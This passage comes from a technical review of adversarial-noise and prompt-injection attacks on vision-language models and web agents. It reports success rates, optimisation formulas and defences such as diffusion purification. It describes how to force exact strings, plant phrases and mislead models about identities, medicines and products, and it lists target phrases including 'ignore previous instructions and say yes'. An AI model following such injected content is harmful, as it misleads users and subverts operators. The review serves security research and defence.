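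Even in the right place, the target string often did not work as a command. The string appeared in 84.5 per cent of 600 cases across five models. The agent's software recognised the intended action in 47.0 per cent of cases, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3 per cent. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, produced the string every time but never the effect. Part of the drop may come from the change of setting, since Liu and colleagues describe the first measurement as offline, while the other two involved live web pages that the browser could crop or compress.

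An attacker can prepare for movement by training the patch in many positions. Bailey and colleagues placed their moving patches at random locations during both training and testing, which made the task much harder. A fixed patch covering 7 per cent of the image forced the sentence 95 per cent of the time, while a moving patch had to cover 51 per cent to reach a similar rate.

The moving patches also came to look different. Many of them developed words from the target sentence, including "malware", "guide" and "download". One also developed a downward arrow and what looks like the Windows logo. Drawing these words and symbols was not part of the optimiser's objective.

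Bailey and colleagues suggest that a fixed patch can exploit quirks of the model that depend on the patch's exact location. A moving patch needs features that the model interprets the same way everywhere, such as a legible word. CLIP has learned to recognise some text, so drawing the word "malware" is one way to make "malware" a more likely output. The patches also had no limit on how much their pixels could change, so the optimiser could produce visible shapes, in effect partly reproducing the rendered-text attack.

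The moving patches survived added random noise and JPEG compression better than the other images, which fits this explanation. But Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether the attack works without the words, so it's uncertain how much of the effect came from the model reading them.

Moving patches also often failed in a later replication. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with the same sentence and exact-match rule while testing defences. Without a defence, noise across the whole image succeeded 100 per cent of the time at budgets of 16/255 and above, as did fixed patches 80 and 100 pixels wide. Moving patches succeeded 48 per cent of the time at 320 pixels wide and 9 per cent at 400.

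The larger patch did worse, which is odd because it gives the attacker more of the image to alter. In the email attack, the larger patch did better, with a success rate of 42 per cent compared with 0 per cent for the smaller one. The results for moving patches may therefore depend heavily on how well each search happened to go.

WebMirage was less affected by movement. Han and colleagues trained its noise on many versions of a page, with the altered picture in different places and next to different products. In a controlled test, the success rate fell only from 96.8 to 85.6 per cent after three changes of position. But the goal was also easier, because the agent only had to choose the altered picture and give its current label. A picture could achieve this from any position by looking like the best match, whereas AgentHijack needed the agent to produce a complete command.

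### Cleaning the image first

A service can try to remove the adversarial noise before the image reaches the model. Diffusion purification does this by adding random noise and then using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it. The random noise masks the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model fills in what a normal picture would probably look like. When Zhang and colleagues applied a purifier called DiffPure, the success rate for forcing the sentence was 0 per cent for every noise budget and patch.

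Purification can also damage text that belongs in the picture, so the defence may itself cause wrong answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for the combined price of two bottles of wine. The model answers 249.98, the correct total, from the original image, but 233.98 from the purified one.

Much of this damage may be avoidable. Purifiers often shrink images to the small size their diffusion model was built for, which blurs fine print. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with purifying overlapping tiles of the full-size image. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, while purifying full-size tiles lowered it by 4.0. The smaller loss required a majority vote over 20 purified copies, each taking about 1.4 seconds. Averaging the scores from four copies instead raised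 the loss to 10.8 points.

Lin and colleagues also tested full-size purification on simulated shop pages, where an attacker altered one product photograph to make an agent choose it. They allowed visible changes of up to 64/255 and optimised the noise to survive compression and resizing. With purification, the agent chose correctly 85.0 per cent of the time. Simple filters that harmed clean images no more than purification did, such as JPEG compression, achieved at most 40.0 per cent. When the attacker knew about the purifier and optimised the noise through it, accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent. These tests measured product choices, so they don't show how often an attacker could still force an exact string through a full-size purifier.

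Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation and doesn't change the pixels. They set short runs of visual tokens to zero, one run after another, and found that zeroing most runs had little effect on the attack, but a few narrow runs were essential to it. This fits the earlier finding that a single vector can make a language model recite a long text.

Their defence measures how strongly each visual token influences the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer, and sets the most influential 5 per cent to zero. For noise across the whole image, this reduced the success rate of the forced sentence from 100 per cent to between 0 and 5.5 per cent. It added only about 0.2 seconds to a response that normally took 3.3 seconds, whereas DiffPure added almost four seconds. However, it also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language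 models, from 62.3 to 56.8.

Zhang and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who knew about it, but those attackers attempted only jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with harmful requests. The best of these attacks succeeded 32 per cent of the time. It is unknown how well the defence would work against an informed attacker who wants an exact string.

### How closely the weights must match

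Access to one vision-language model's weights is not enough to force exact strings on another. When Bailey and colleagues tested images made for LLaVA on another open model, BLIP-2, and images made for BLIP-2 on LLaVA, the exact sentence never appeared. They then optimised a single image for LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, at the same time. It forced the sentence 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the sentence became somewhat more likely there.

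Noise made for one model transfers better to its close relatives than to unrelated models. When Han and colleagues tested their noise on newer versions or variants of the original model, the agent made the intended click 81 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 24 per cent for unrelated models. A click requires only a few correct tokens, so a long string would probably transfer less well. Even so, a company that adapts an open model and keeps its version private may remain exposed to noise computed on the original.

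## What noise changes in models the attacker cannot inspect

A transfer attack usually aims for a chosen meaning rather than exact text, because an attacker without the victim model's weights cannot calculate how to make it more likely to output a string such as 48913. The attacker chooses a target picture and alters the original image until several surrogate encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the target. If the victim's encoder represents images similarly, the victim will tend to describe the altered image as if it were the target.

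An attacker who wants the assistant to call the blue jacket red could use a photograph of a red jacket as the target. With m surrogate encoders f₁, …, fₘ, the search is:

maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(y)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the noise and y is the target picture. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

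This method is poorly suited to the order number. The natural target picture would be the same photograph with 48913 on the tag. Caption training hardly rewards distinguishing the two numbers, so the similarity of the two pictures would probably be close to 1 before the attack began. That would leave little room for gradient steps to increase it.

### Why the gist carries over

Encoders differ in design and training images, but those trained on captions all have to recognise the main objects and the setting, because captions usually name them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this overlap to build M-Attack, which they describe in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They found that when earlier transfer attacks on commercial models failed, the noise was spread almost evenly across the picture and had no recognisable details. Some of the attacked models called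 these pictures "blurry" or "abstract", so the noise had affected their answers without conveying the target.

At every step, M-Attack crops a random region covering half to all of the image, enlarges it, and moves its embedding towards the target's, so many different regions have to resemble the target. When Li and colleagues matched the whole image to the whole target, they got the highest similarity between the two but the lowest success rate on commercial models. Part of that similarity probably depended on quirks of the surrogate models.

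In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable M-Attack's gradients are. They compared the gradients from successive crops within the area that both crops covered. The cosine similarity was almost zero even though the pixels there largely coincide, so the pixel changes computed from one crop were nearly unrelated to those computed from the next. Part of the mismatch arises because M-Attack also crops the target picture at random. But even with a fixed target, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80 per cent of their combined area.

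The main cause is the encoder's fixed patch grid, which is probably also why the AgentHijack patches failed when they were moved. Shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch, and later layers spread those changes across the whole image. In ResNet-50, an older kind of network without such a grid, the gradients stayed similar when the crops overlapped widely.

Zhao, Li and colleagues split the gradient from crop k into two parts:

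gₖ = μ + ξₖ

The first part, μ, is common to all crops, and ξₖ depends on where the crop happens to fall. Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step. This preserves μ, while the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single crop and ρ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If those parts are uncorrelated, averaging ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth. M-Attack-V2 uses ten crops, and its gradients at successive steps reach a similarity of about 0.2.

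Averaging favours pixel changes that work wherever the grid falls, such as those that make a region look more like a train. A 2 and a 9 on the tag differ in a few strokes within one or two patches, so averaging probably removes most of the changes that favour one digit over another. This is an inference from the gradients, since these experiments targeted whole pictures rather than strings.

The attack's success also depends on the choice of surrogate encoders. Noise built on two encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 and 59 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Noise built on two encoders with 14-pixel patches succeeded 6 per cent of the time on Claude and 92 per cent on Gemini. The encoders in the two pairs also differ in size, so patch size may not explain the whole difference. Noise built on four encoders, with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, succeeded 67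 per cent of the time on Claude and 97 per cent on Gemini.

### Pictures and sentences as targets

An attacker could skip the target picture and move the image's embedding towards that of a sentence, such as "a red jacket". But CLIP's training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so the embeddings of an image and its caption can differ. In practice, image embeddings occupy one region of the space and text embeddings another, and a photograph is often closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. Moving an image's embedding towards a sentence's therefore takes it towards a region where ordinary photographs don't lie, and models may differ in how they respond to the result.

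In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target, a sentence and a picture generated from it. They used the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues at a budget of 8/255. When the goal was to replace the description of the whole scene, the picture worked better on all five open models. On BLIP-2, for example, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time with the picture and 61 per cent with the sentence.

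However, the written target did slightly better than the generated picture on all five models when the goal was to change the answer to a single question. It also did better on GPT-4 (10.4 against 8.0 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 (6.2 against 5.4 per cent). The picture may lose its advantage on this task because it contains much besides the intended detail. A sentence is a poor target for a whole scene, but the evidence is less clear for a single attribute.

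A second sentence can improve a written target. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, attacked web agents by altering one picture on a page. To make a black phone look white to the model, they maximised the difference between two similarities:

cos(f(x + δ), h("a white cellphone")) − cos(f(x + δ), h("a black cellphone"))

Here f is the image encoder and h is the text encoder. If all embeddings have length 1, this equals f(x + δ) · (h(white) − h(black)). Any component that the two sentence embeddings share cancels out, including any that only distinguishes text from images.

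GPT-4V wrote a caption equivalent to the target 71 per cent of the time when the noise was built on four CLIP models. Without the second sentence, the rate was 46 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second sentence helps by moving the image away from its original meaning, which is consistent with the cancellation. When the noise was built on only one of the four models, the rate was between 9 and 31 per cent.

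A written target can also leave traces of its wording in the image. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) started from a random image and optimised it to match the embedding of "Elon Musk is smoking". The result showed a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". The encoder's partial ability to read had affected the image, but the full sentence did not appear.

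### How often current models follow the target picture

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on 100 pairs of original and target pictures with a budget of 16/255. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade how well each victim model's reply matched the target's meaning, and counted every score above 0.3 as a success. They also checked the replies against keywords people chose for each target. The table shows how many replies counted as successes and how many contained at least a quarter, at least half or all of the keywords.

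| Victim model | Judge's verdict | A quarter of the keywords | Half of the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 78% | 57% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 95% | 83% | 47% |

The keywords are everyday words for things such as the main subject, the action or the setting. Even so, when a reply must contain all of them, the success rate drops from 61 to 16 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97 to 48 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A reply with every keyword is still far from an exact match, because the words may appear in any order and in any sentence.

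The results vary between runs. In another set of runs at the same budget, the success rate according to the judge was 68 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 64 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 58 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, 18 points below its figure in the table. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave 53, 52 and 61 per cent. Strengthening the surrogates with a small open vision-language model and another image encoder raised the success rate to 73 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 75 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, and the share of replies with all keywords to 29 and 28 per cent.

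A smaller noise budget weakens the attack considerably on some models. At 8/255, the attack succeeded 44 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 51 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol, but still 98 per cent on Grok 4.7. At 4/255, the three rates were 13, 20 and 57 per cent. Even at 16/255, the noise is fairly hard to notice. People who knew that some of the images were altered identified 42 per cent of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27 per cent at 8/255.

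Older attacks succeed much less often on newer GPT models. The original M-Attack's success rate exceeded 90 per cent on GPT-4o but reached only 40 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues reached at most 3 per cent on either of these newer models. But newer models are not always harder to mislead. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 67 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 and 97 per cent on the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, although different models judged the two tests.

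More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model either. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes noticed something suspicious in an image and zoomed in on it. By the judge's rule, 98 per cent of its final answers still followed the target picture, and 23 per cent contained all the keywords.

### False verdicts, mistaken identities and product choices

Changing the gist can do harm even when the attacker cannot control the wording. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues studied such cases in May 2026 with GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Llama 4 Maverick and several image generators. They used ordinary projected gradient descent on a set of public CLIP models, usually limiting the perturbation to 8/255.

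In one test, noise moved the embeddings of photographs of eight well-documented historical events towards that of the words "fake news". Models were then asked whether the events were real. Averaged over five attempts per photograph, the share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for a Gemini image model. Changing a verdict between real and fake requires only one bit of control.

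Identity is harder to change. The researchers took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images. The table shows how often each model failed to name the person in the original photograph, and how often it named the person the attacker had chosen.

| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the chosen person |
|---|---|---|
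| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. At 4/255, hardly any attempts produced the chosen name. Noise worked better between people of the same gender, so resemblance helped the attacker. The test excluded GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people.

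Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22 to 100 per cent in their larger tests, but this range covers two kinds of success. The lowest figure is how often Gemini named the person the researchers had chosen. The highest comes from a test with explicit photographs, which three image generators had refused to redraw as cartoons. After the researchers added noise meant to make models read the photographs as pictures of dolls, Grok's generator accepted every request. This shows that the safety check failed, but not that the model described the target picture correctly.

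The evidence on product choice consists mostly of single examples, and a choice between two products again conveys only one bit of information. All the models tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but they all recommended the $50 watch once noise had moved its picture towards that of a Rolex. Noise with a budget of only 4/255 moved a picture of an Apple Watch towards that of a toy watch made of candy, which led most models to recommend a competing product.

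Some replies in these experiments contained exact words that did not appear in the picture. Grok named "Elon Musk" in answers about other people and described a pair of worn-out shoes as having "Air Jordan" styling. The noise only had to convey who or what the picture supposedly showed, because the language model could already produce the correctly spelled name. An attacker can therefore sometimes get an exact string from an unknown model if the string is the familiar name of something recognisable. This method does not extend to a random order number or wallet address, because no recognisable picture represents it.

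### What happens when the picture contains text

The noise was less effective when the picture contained prominent text. A budget of 8/255 was enough for most photographs, but Zhang and colleagues needed 32/255 for medicine boxes with printed names. At that strength, they altered a picture of a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, so that models would see it as more like a picture of a prenatal supplement. Five models called it safe in every attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave the right warning. Replies to such images often mentioned the original printed text.

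They found a similar limit with a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest. When they altered only the photograph in it, no model named Elon Musk, their chosen target. When they altered the whole screenshot, including the text, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named him in all five attempts. The title of a second article, about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, included his name, but five of the six models still named Musk every time.

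The outcome also depended on the question. "Who is this?" encourages the model to rely on the picture's general appearance. When the researchers asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline correctly despite the noise and found the right name through a web search. A question about an order number likewise directs the model to the printed text, which in that case is what the attacker wants it to misread.

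Text outside the picture can also weaken the attack. Wu and colleagues placed an altered picture on a blank page with three ordinary ones and asked GPT-4V to select the picture that fitted the attacker's description. When text on the page described the original picture, the attack's success rate fell from 55 to 38 per cent with fairly large pictures and from 29 to 13 per cent with the smallest.

### Colour, material and number

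Making a model call a jacket red without changing the rest of its description is harder than making it describe a different scene. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) gave an early example of noise that misleads a model about one thing but not others. It used the target model's own image encoder to create noise that weakened the match between a picture of two sheep and the phrase "a photo of a sheep". The model, a version of LLaVA, then answered questions about the sheep wrongly but answered several others correctly.

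Larger tests gave similar results. Noise at 8/255 severely damaged general descriptions, cutting the share of InstructBLIP's captions that led to the right image description from 37.8 to 1.9 per cent. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, the accuracy of the attacked encoders fell below 1 per cent, but that of the complete models fell by less than 7 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the complete models lost less accuracy because many questions concern something other than the attacked object and because the written question supplies useful context. If the context is enough to answer a question, a correct answer doesn't show that the model still perceives the picture correctly. These attacks also only drove the model away from the right answer, without steering it towards a particular new one.

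Cao and colleagues did choose the new answer. For each picture, they selected one question to attack and another about an unrelated part of the image. Their surrogate contained a Q-Former, a connecting part that summarises the image in 32 lists of numbers. The attack moves these outputs towards the false answer and adds a penalty for changing the ones that have little to do with it:

L = L_target + λ Σᵢ ‖qᵢ(x + δ) − qᵢ(x)‖²

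Here qᵢ is the i-th output, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The sum runs over the 29 outputs least similar to the false answer, so the other three can change without penalty. On BLIP-2, the penalty raised accuracy on the unrelated questions from 80.6 to 85.2 per cent, while the attack's success rate stayed at about 83 per cent.

At 8/255, this attack produced the chosen answer 52 to 86 per cent of the time on five open models, each attacked through a surrogate with the same image encoder. On GPT-4, whose encoder was unknown, the rate was 16.6 per cent, and the model still answered 93.2 per cent of the unrelated questions correctly. On Gemini 2.5, the best rate was 10.6 per cent, from the version without the penalty. Some of these successes may be luck, especially on questions with few likely answers, such as those about colour.

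For colour, the evidence from closed models consists of individual examples. In one, GPT-4 described a person's coat as blue, the colour the attacker had chosen, and still described the cobbled street, the umbrella and the rain. In another, the target was to turn a brown house red, and the noise raised the similarity between the surrogate's output and the word "red" from 0.18 to 0.36. Several of Wu and colleagues' targets also included colours, such as "a blue boat" and "a red chair", but their 71 per cent success rate isn't a rate for colour because it also covers targets such as a guitar or an empty table. *PDA* (2026), a paper on a defence, shows noise causing models to misreport the colour of clothing, the type of soup and whether a scene is in daylight, but the attacker hadn't chosen those wrong answers.

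There is even less evidence for other attributes. Cao and colleagues changed MiniGPT-4's answer about a material from "wood" to "metal" and GPT-4's answer about an animal from a cat to a dog, while unrelated answers stayed correct. Wu and colleagues included "three adults" among their targets but gave no success rate for numbers. The attack in *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) made a model count two animals instead of three, but it distorts the image with wrinkle patterns rather than the kind of noise discussed here.

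Changes to a single answer also seem fragile. JPEG compression reduced the success rate of Cao and colleagues' attack from 83 to 22 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 65 to 14 per cent on LLaVA. M-Attack-V2, which replaces the whole scene and uses twice the budget, still succeeded 97 per cent of the time on GPT-4o after compression.

None of these studies tests a colour and an exact string on the same images with the same attack. Wu and colleagues come closest, because their agents sometimes used an open captioning model to describe pictures for GPT-4V or GPT-4o. Using the captioning model's weights and a noise budget of 16/256, the researchers made it write long false captions, and 11 of the 12 published examples match the target exactly. One caption included a false price of $500, and another gave a false name for the seller.

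The reported results for the transfer attack on GPT-4V cover only whether a caption had the intended meaning, with no separate result for the target text "Pittsburgh". The two attacks also had different targets, so comparing them cannot show how much harder a string is than a colour when the attacker doesn't know the model.

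## Planting a new phrase with noise built on other models

An attacker may want an assistant to write "visit www.example.com" when shown a photograph of a jacket. Making the jacket resemble another object doesn't help, because no object or scene stands for that sentence. Two studies from 2026 tried to plant such phrases without optimising the final noise on the target model, with very different results. Liu and Lao found anything related to their phrases in only about 1 per cent of answers. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 82 per cent on commercial models.

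### Turning a phrase into noise

VisInject, Liu and Lao's attack, combines two existing methods. In the first stage, the attacker optimises a whole image, u, instead of noise for a particular photograph. Several open vision-language models should answer any question about u with the chosen phrase, t:

minimise Σᵢ −log pᵢ(t | u, question) over all images u

The sum runs over the models, and each of the 2,000 steps uses a question chosen at random from a list of 60. The finished image is an abstract pattern that does not look like a photograph.

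The second stage converts this pattern into faint noise for ordinary pictures. It uses the decoder network from *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which takes the CLIP embedding of a target picture and produces noise. During training, Zhang and colleagues added the noise to unrelated pictures and rewarded the decoder when CLIP gave the result nearly the same embedding as the target. After 520,000 training steps on a collection of 400 million web images, the decoder could produce noise for a new target in a single pass, without a gradient search.

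Liu and Lao use the abstract pattern as the target. With E for CLIP's image encoder and D for the decoder, the altered photograph is

x′ = x + clip(D(E(u)), −16/255, 16/255)

where clip cuts off any change beyond the noise budget. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 14 levels per pixel value. The noise therefore uses most of the 16 levels it may use.

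The experiment used seven phrases and seven pictures. Three of the pictures are photographs, and the other four contain text: a scanned shipping bill, a web page, a code editor and a chat window. The four models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and BLIP-2, were small and open. Liu and Lao built the abstract patterns on groups of two, three and four of these models. They asked every model in the group 15 questions, once with the clean picture and once with the altered one. That makes 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of answers.

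The first stage had therefore already used gradients from every model they tested. The experiment shows how well a phrase is preserved when it passes through CLIP and the decoder. It doesn't measure how well the attack works on an unknown model, which would presumably be harder to attack.

### Disturbed answers and planted phrases

Liu and Lao counted an answer as disturbed if its similarity ratio with the clean answer was below 0.85. By this rule, which also counts harmless rewording, the noise disturbed 66.4 per cent of the pairs. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found a substantial change of content in 46.6 per cent of the pairs. It found something related to the target phrase in only 50 pairs (0.756 per cent), and rated two of those as verbatim or nearly so.

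BLIP-2 accounted for 2,205 of the pairs, a third of the total, and its answers never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that its connecting part, the Q-Former, filters out the noise and might serve as a defence. But they also note that BLIP-2 just repeated the question for both clean and altered pictures. It would do the same for any picture, so its unchanged answers don't show whether it is robust. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, noise with half this budget had misled BLIP-2 in 69 per cent of cases.

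Without BLIP-2, the noise changed nearly every answer, and the judge rated the change as substantial in 70 per cent. Content related to the target appeared in 50 of 4,410 pairs, or 1.1 per cent.

BLIP-2 also explains an apparent benefit of using more surrogates. The share of disturbed answers rose from 50.0 per cent with two models to 66.2 with three and 74.7 with four. BLIP-2 gave half of the answers with two models, a third with three and a quarter with four. If the noise disturbed every answer from the other models and none from BLIP-2, the shares would be 50, 66.7 and 75 per cent, almost exactly what Liu and Lao measured. Related content didn't become more common either, appearing in 1.4, 1.3 and 1.0 per cent of pairs among the models other than BLIP-2.

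The table shows the number of hits for each phrase, out of 630 pairs from the three models that responded to the pictures.

| Target phrase | Anything related | A closely related phrase or better | Verbatim or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| "visit www.example.com" | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| "buy now with 50 percent discount today" | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| "tell me your card number" | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| "the election was rigged and stolen" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
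| "contact support@fakecorp.com for help" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "best computer brand is apple" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "ignore previous instructions and say yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the hits in the first column match the phrase only weakly. For the election phrase, the hits include descriptions of a photograph as a collage of text with fragments such as "PRESIDENT" and "CINEMA". For the discount phrase, one model described a picture of a dog as showing advertisements and posters.

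The four pictures with text account for 29 hits and the three photographs for 21, or 1.2 and 1.1 per cent of their pairs. The chat window had none. Overall, these counts don't support Liu and Lao's claim that the hits cluster on screenshots and documents, where text is expected anyway. The claim may still hold for the closest matches, since both verbatim hits came from the code editor.

### The code screenshot and the shipping bill

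When Liu and Lao asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract all the text from the clean screenshot of a Python program, it listed the program's opening lines, which load standard modules. With the altered screenshot, the model described open tabs in a web browser or code editor and gave "http://www.example.com" as the visible text. The second verbatim hit appears to come from the same screenshot and question, with noise built on the group of four models instead of three.

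The address is correct, but the word "visit" is missing, so the answer would not have matched a search for the full target phrase. The address is also unusually easy to produce, because example.com is a standard placeholder in manuals and sample code and so appears very often in language models' training data. A model that can no longer read a screenshot might make up a plausible web address and arrive at this one without any help from the attacker. Liu and Lao scored each answer only against its own target phrase. Counting how often noise made for the other six phrases produced the same address would show how much of the result is due to the attack.

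DeepSeek-VL-1.3B correctly identified the clean shipping bill as a bill from Zertron Corporation. With noise made for "tell me your card number", it described a payment receipt from "ZTEHAN CORPORATION" and listed an account number, a bank name and an account holder. The judge graded "account number" as closely related to "card number". The cause is again uncertain, because a model that can't read a bill clearly could invent payment details whatever the target was. In another case, the model gave info@xyzlogistics.com when the attacker wanted support@fakecorp.com. Both are business contact addresses, but a message sent to the first would not reach the attacker.

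The judge, DeepSeek, may have missed some hits. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded 110 of the pairs and found three closely related phrases and six looser ones. DeepSeek rated two of each too low, and it never reported a hit where Claude found none. These cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the true rate might be about twice the measured one, which would still be very low.

Liu and Lao also uploaded the successful code screenshot to a larger model, GPT-4o, through the ChatGPT website and asked the same question. GPT-4o mentioned distortions in the image, transcribed the Python lines correctly and did not write the address. This was a single upload, and they kept no transcript, so it is weak evidence about commercial models in general.

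### Where the wording may have been lost

Liu and Lao suspect that the decoder erases the wording, and its training makes this plausible. The decoder receives one CLIP embedding of the abstract pattern, not the phrase itself, and its training rewarded noise that reproduces the general content of a picture. The first stage optimised the pattern for complete vision-language models with other encoders. The CLIP embedding may not capture whatever makes those models write "visit www.example.com", and might represent the pattern only as a jumble of shapes and letters. That would fit the many answers that describe collages and fragments of text.

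In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the decoder lost much of the detail even when the targets were ordinary photographs. They used a CLIP model to rank the captions of 1,000 pictures by how well each fitted an altered image. With their best version of the attack, a caption of the target picture ranked first 14.8 per cent of the time and in the top ten 48 per cent of the time. The noise often carried the target's general subject but seldom enough detail to single out one picture. On a looser test, GPT-4o mini rated the target's caption as at least partly relevant to the altered image in 38 per cent of cases.

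A mismatch between the encoder and decoder is another possible cause. Liu and Lao describe the encoder as CLIP ViT-B/16 with 768 output numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on the 512 numbers from CLIP ViT-B/32. This may be only a slip in the description. If the experiment did use ViT-B/16, the decoder received embeddings of a kind it had never been trained on, which alone could have scrambled the message.

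Measuring how often the abstract patterns produce the phrase would help show where it is lost. Liu and Lao don't report this, although they propose a similar test for BLIP-2. The 1.1 per cent is therefore a result for one chain of methods, not an upper limit for noise in general. Noise computed directly on a victim model's weights had forced a full sentence 99 per cent of the time at half the budget.

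### Faint letters inside the noise budget

Ding and colleagues take a more direct route with their attack, CoTTA. Like a rendered-text attack, it writes the phrase into the picture, but in letters so faint that they fit within a noise budget of 16/255. The attack first draws the phrase in white on a black background. It then uses the shapes of the letters as a stencil, m, and changes only the pixels under them:

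x_text = x + m ⊙ Δ, where every value of Δ is +16 or −16

The stencil is 1 inside a letter and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. On the jacket's sleeve, a blue value of 120 could become 136 inside a letter and stay at 120 next to it. The text is centred in the picture and may span 5 to 95 per cent of its width and height. The attack adjusts the text's size and angle together with the noise.

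The faint letters have little effect alone, unless the user asks whether the image contains text. Ding and colleagues therefore add noise that strengthens the impression of text. They use the drawn phrase as a target picture, G, and maximise the sum of three similarities:

cos(f(x′), f(G)) + cos(f(x′), h(t)) + (1/P) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(x′), fⱼ(G))

Here x′ is the altered picture, f and h are a surrogate's image and text encoders, t is the phrase, and fⱼ is the image encoder's output for patch j of P. The first term compares the altered picture with the picture of the text, and the second compares it with the phrase. The third compares the two pictures patch by patch, so if a patch of G contains the letter S, the noise pushes the same patch of the jacket towards what the encoder computes for an S. The letters and the noise together must stay within 16/255.

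In each of the 300 rounds, t is one of several paraphrases of the attacker's phrase, so the attack aims at the meaning they share. A string that must be exact, such as a wallet address, has no paraphrases. The three surrogates are CLIP-type encoders, whose original training gave little reward for correct spelling.

Ding and colleagues say the changes are hard to notice, based on example pictures. People looking for ordinary noise at this budget had missed more than half of the altered pictures. But letters have regular shapes, so on a plain surface such as a jacket they may be easier to see than an irregular pattern of the same strength.

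### How the attack fared on commercial models

In the first test, Ding and colleagues asked four commercial models to describe 100 altered pictures. The target was a short instruction such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). In the second test, the models answered 100 science questions that included pictures, and the target was "None of the above". The table gives the results under the study's "hard" criterion.

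| Model | Description: success | Description: average similarity | Question: success | Question: average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

A larger run of the description test, with 1,000 pictures, had success rates of 64.7 per cent on GPT-4o, 54.4 per cent on GPT-5 and 73.2 per cent on Gemini-2.5. The low rates on Claude-4.5 may depend on the choice of surrogates. The improved M-Attack, which used a different set of surrogates, changed what Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw in 97 per cent of cases.

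Ding and colleagues write that the hard criterion requires the exact target sentence. In practice, a language model judged how similar the answer was to the target, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The average scores limit how many of these successes can have been complete. Suppose that a share s of GPT-4o's descriptions received the full score of 1. The other successes scored at least 0.3 and the failures at least 0, so

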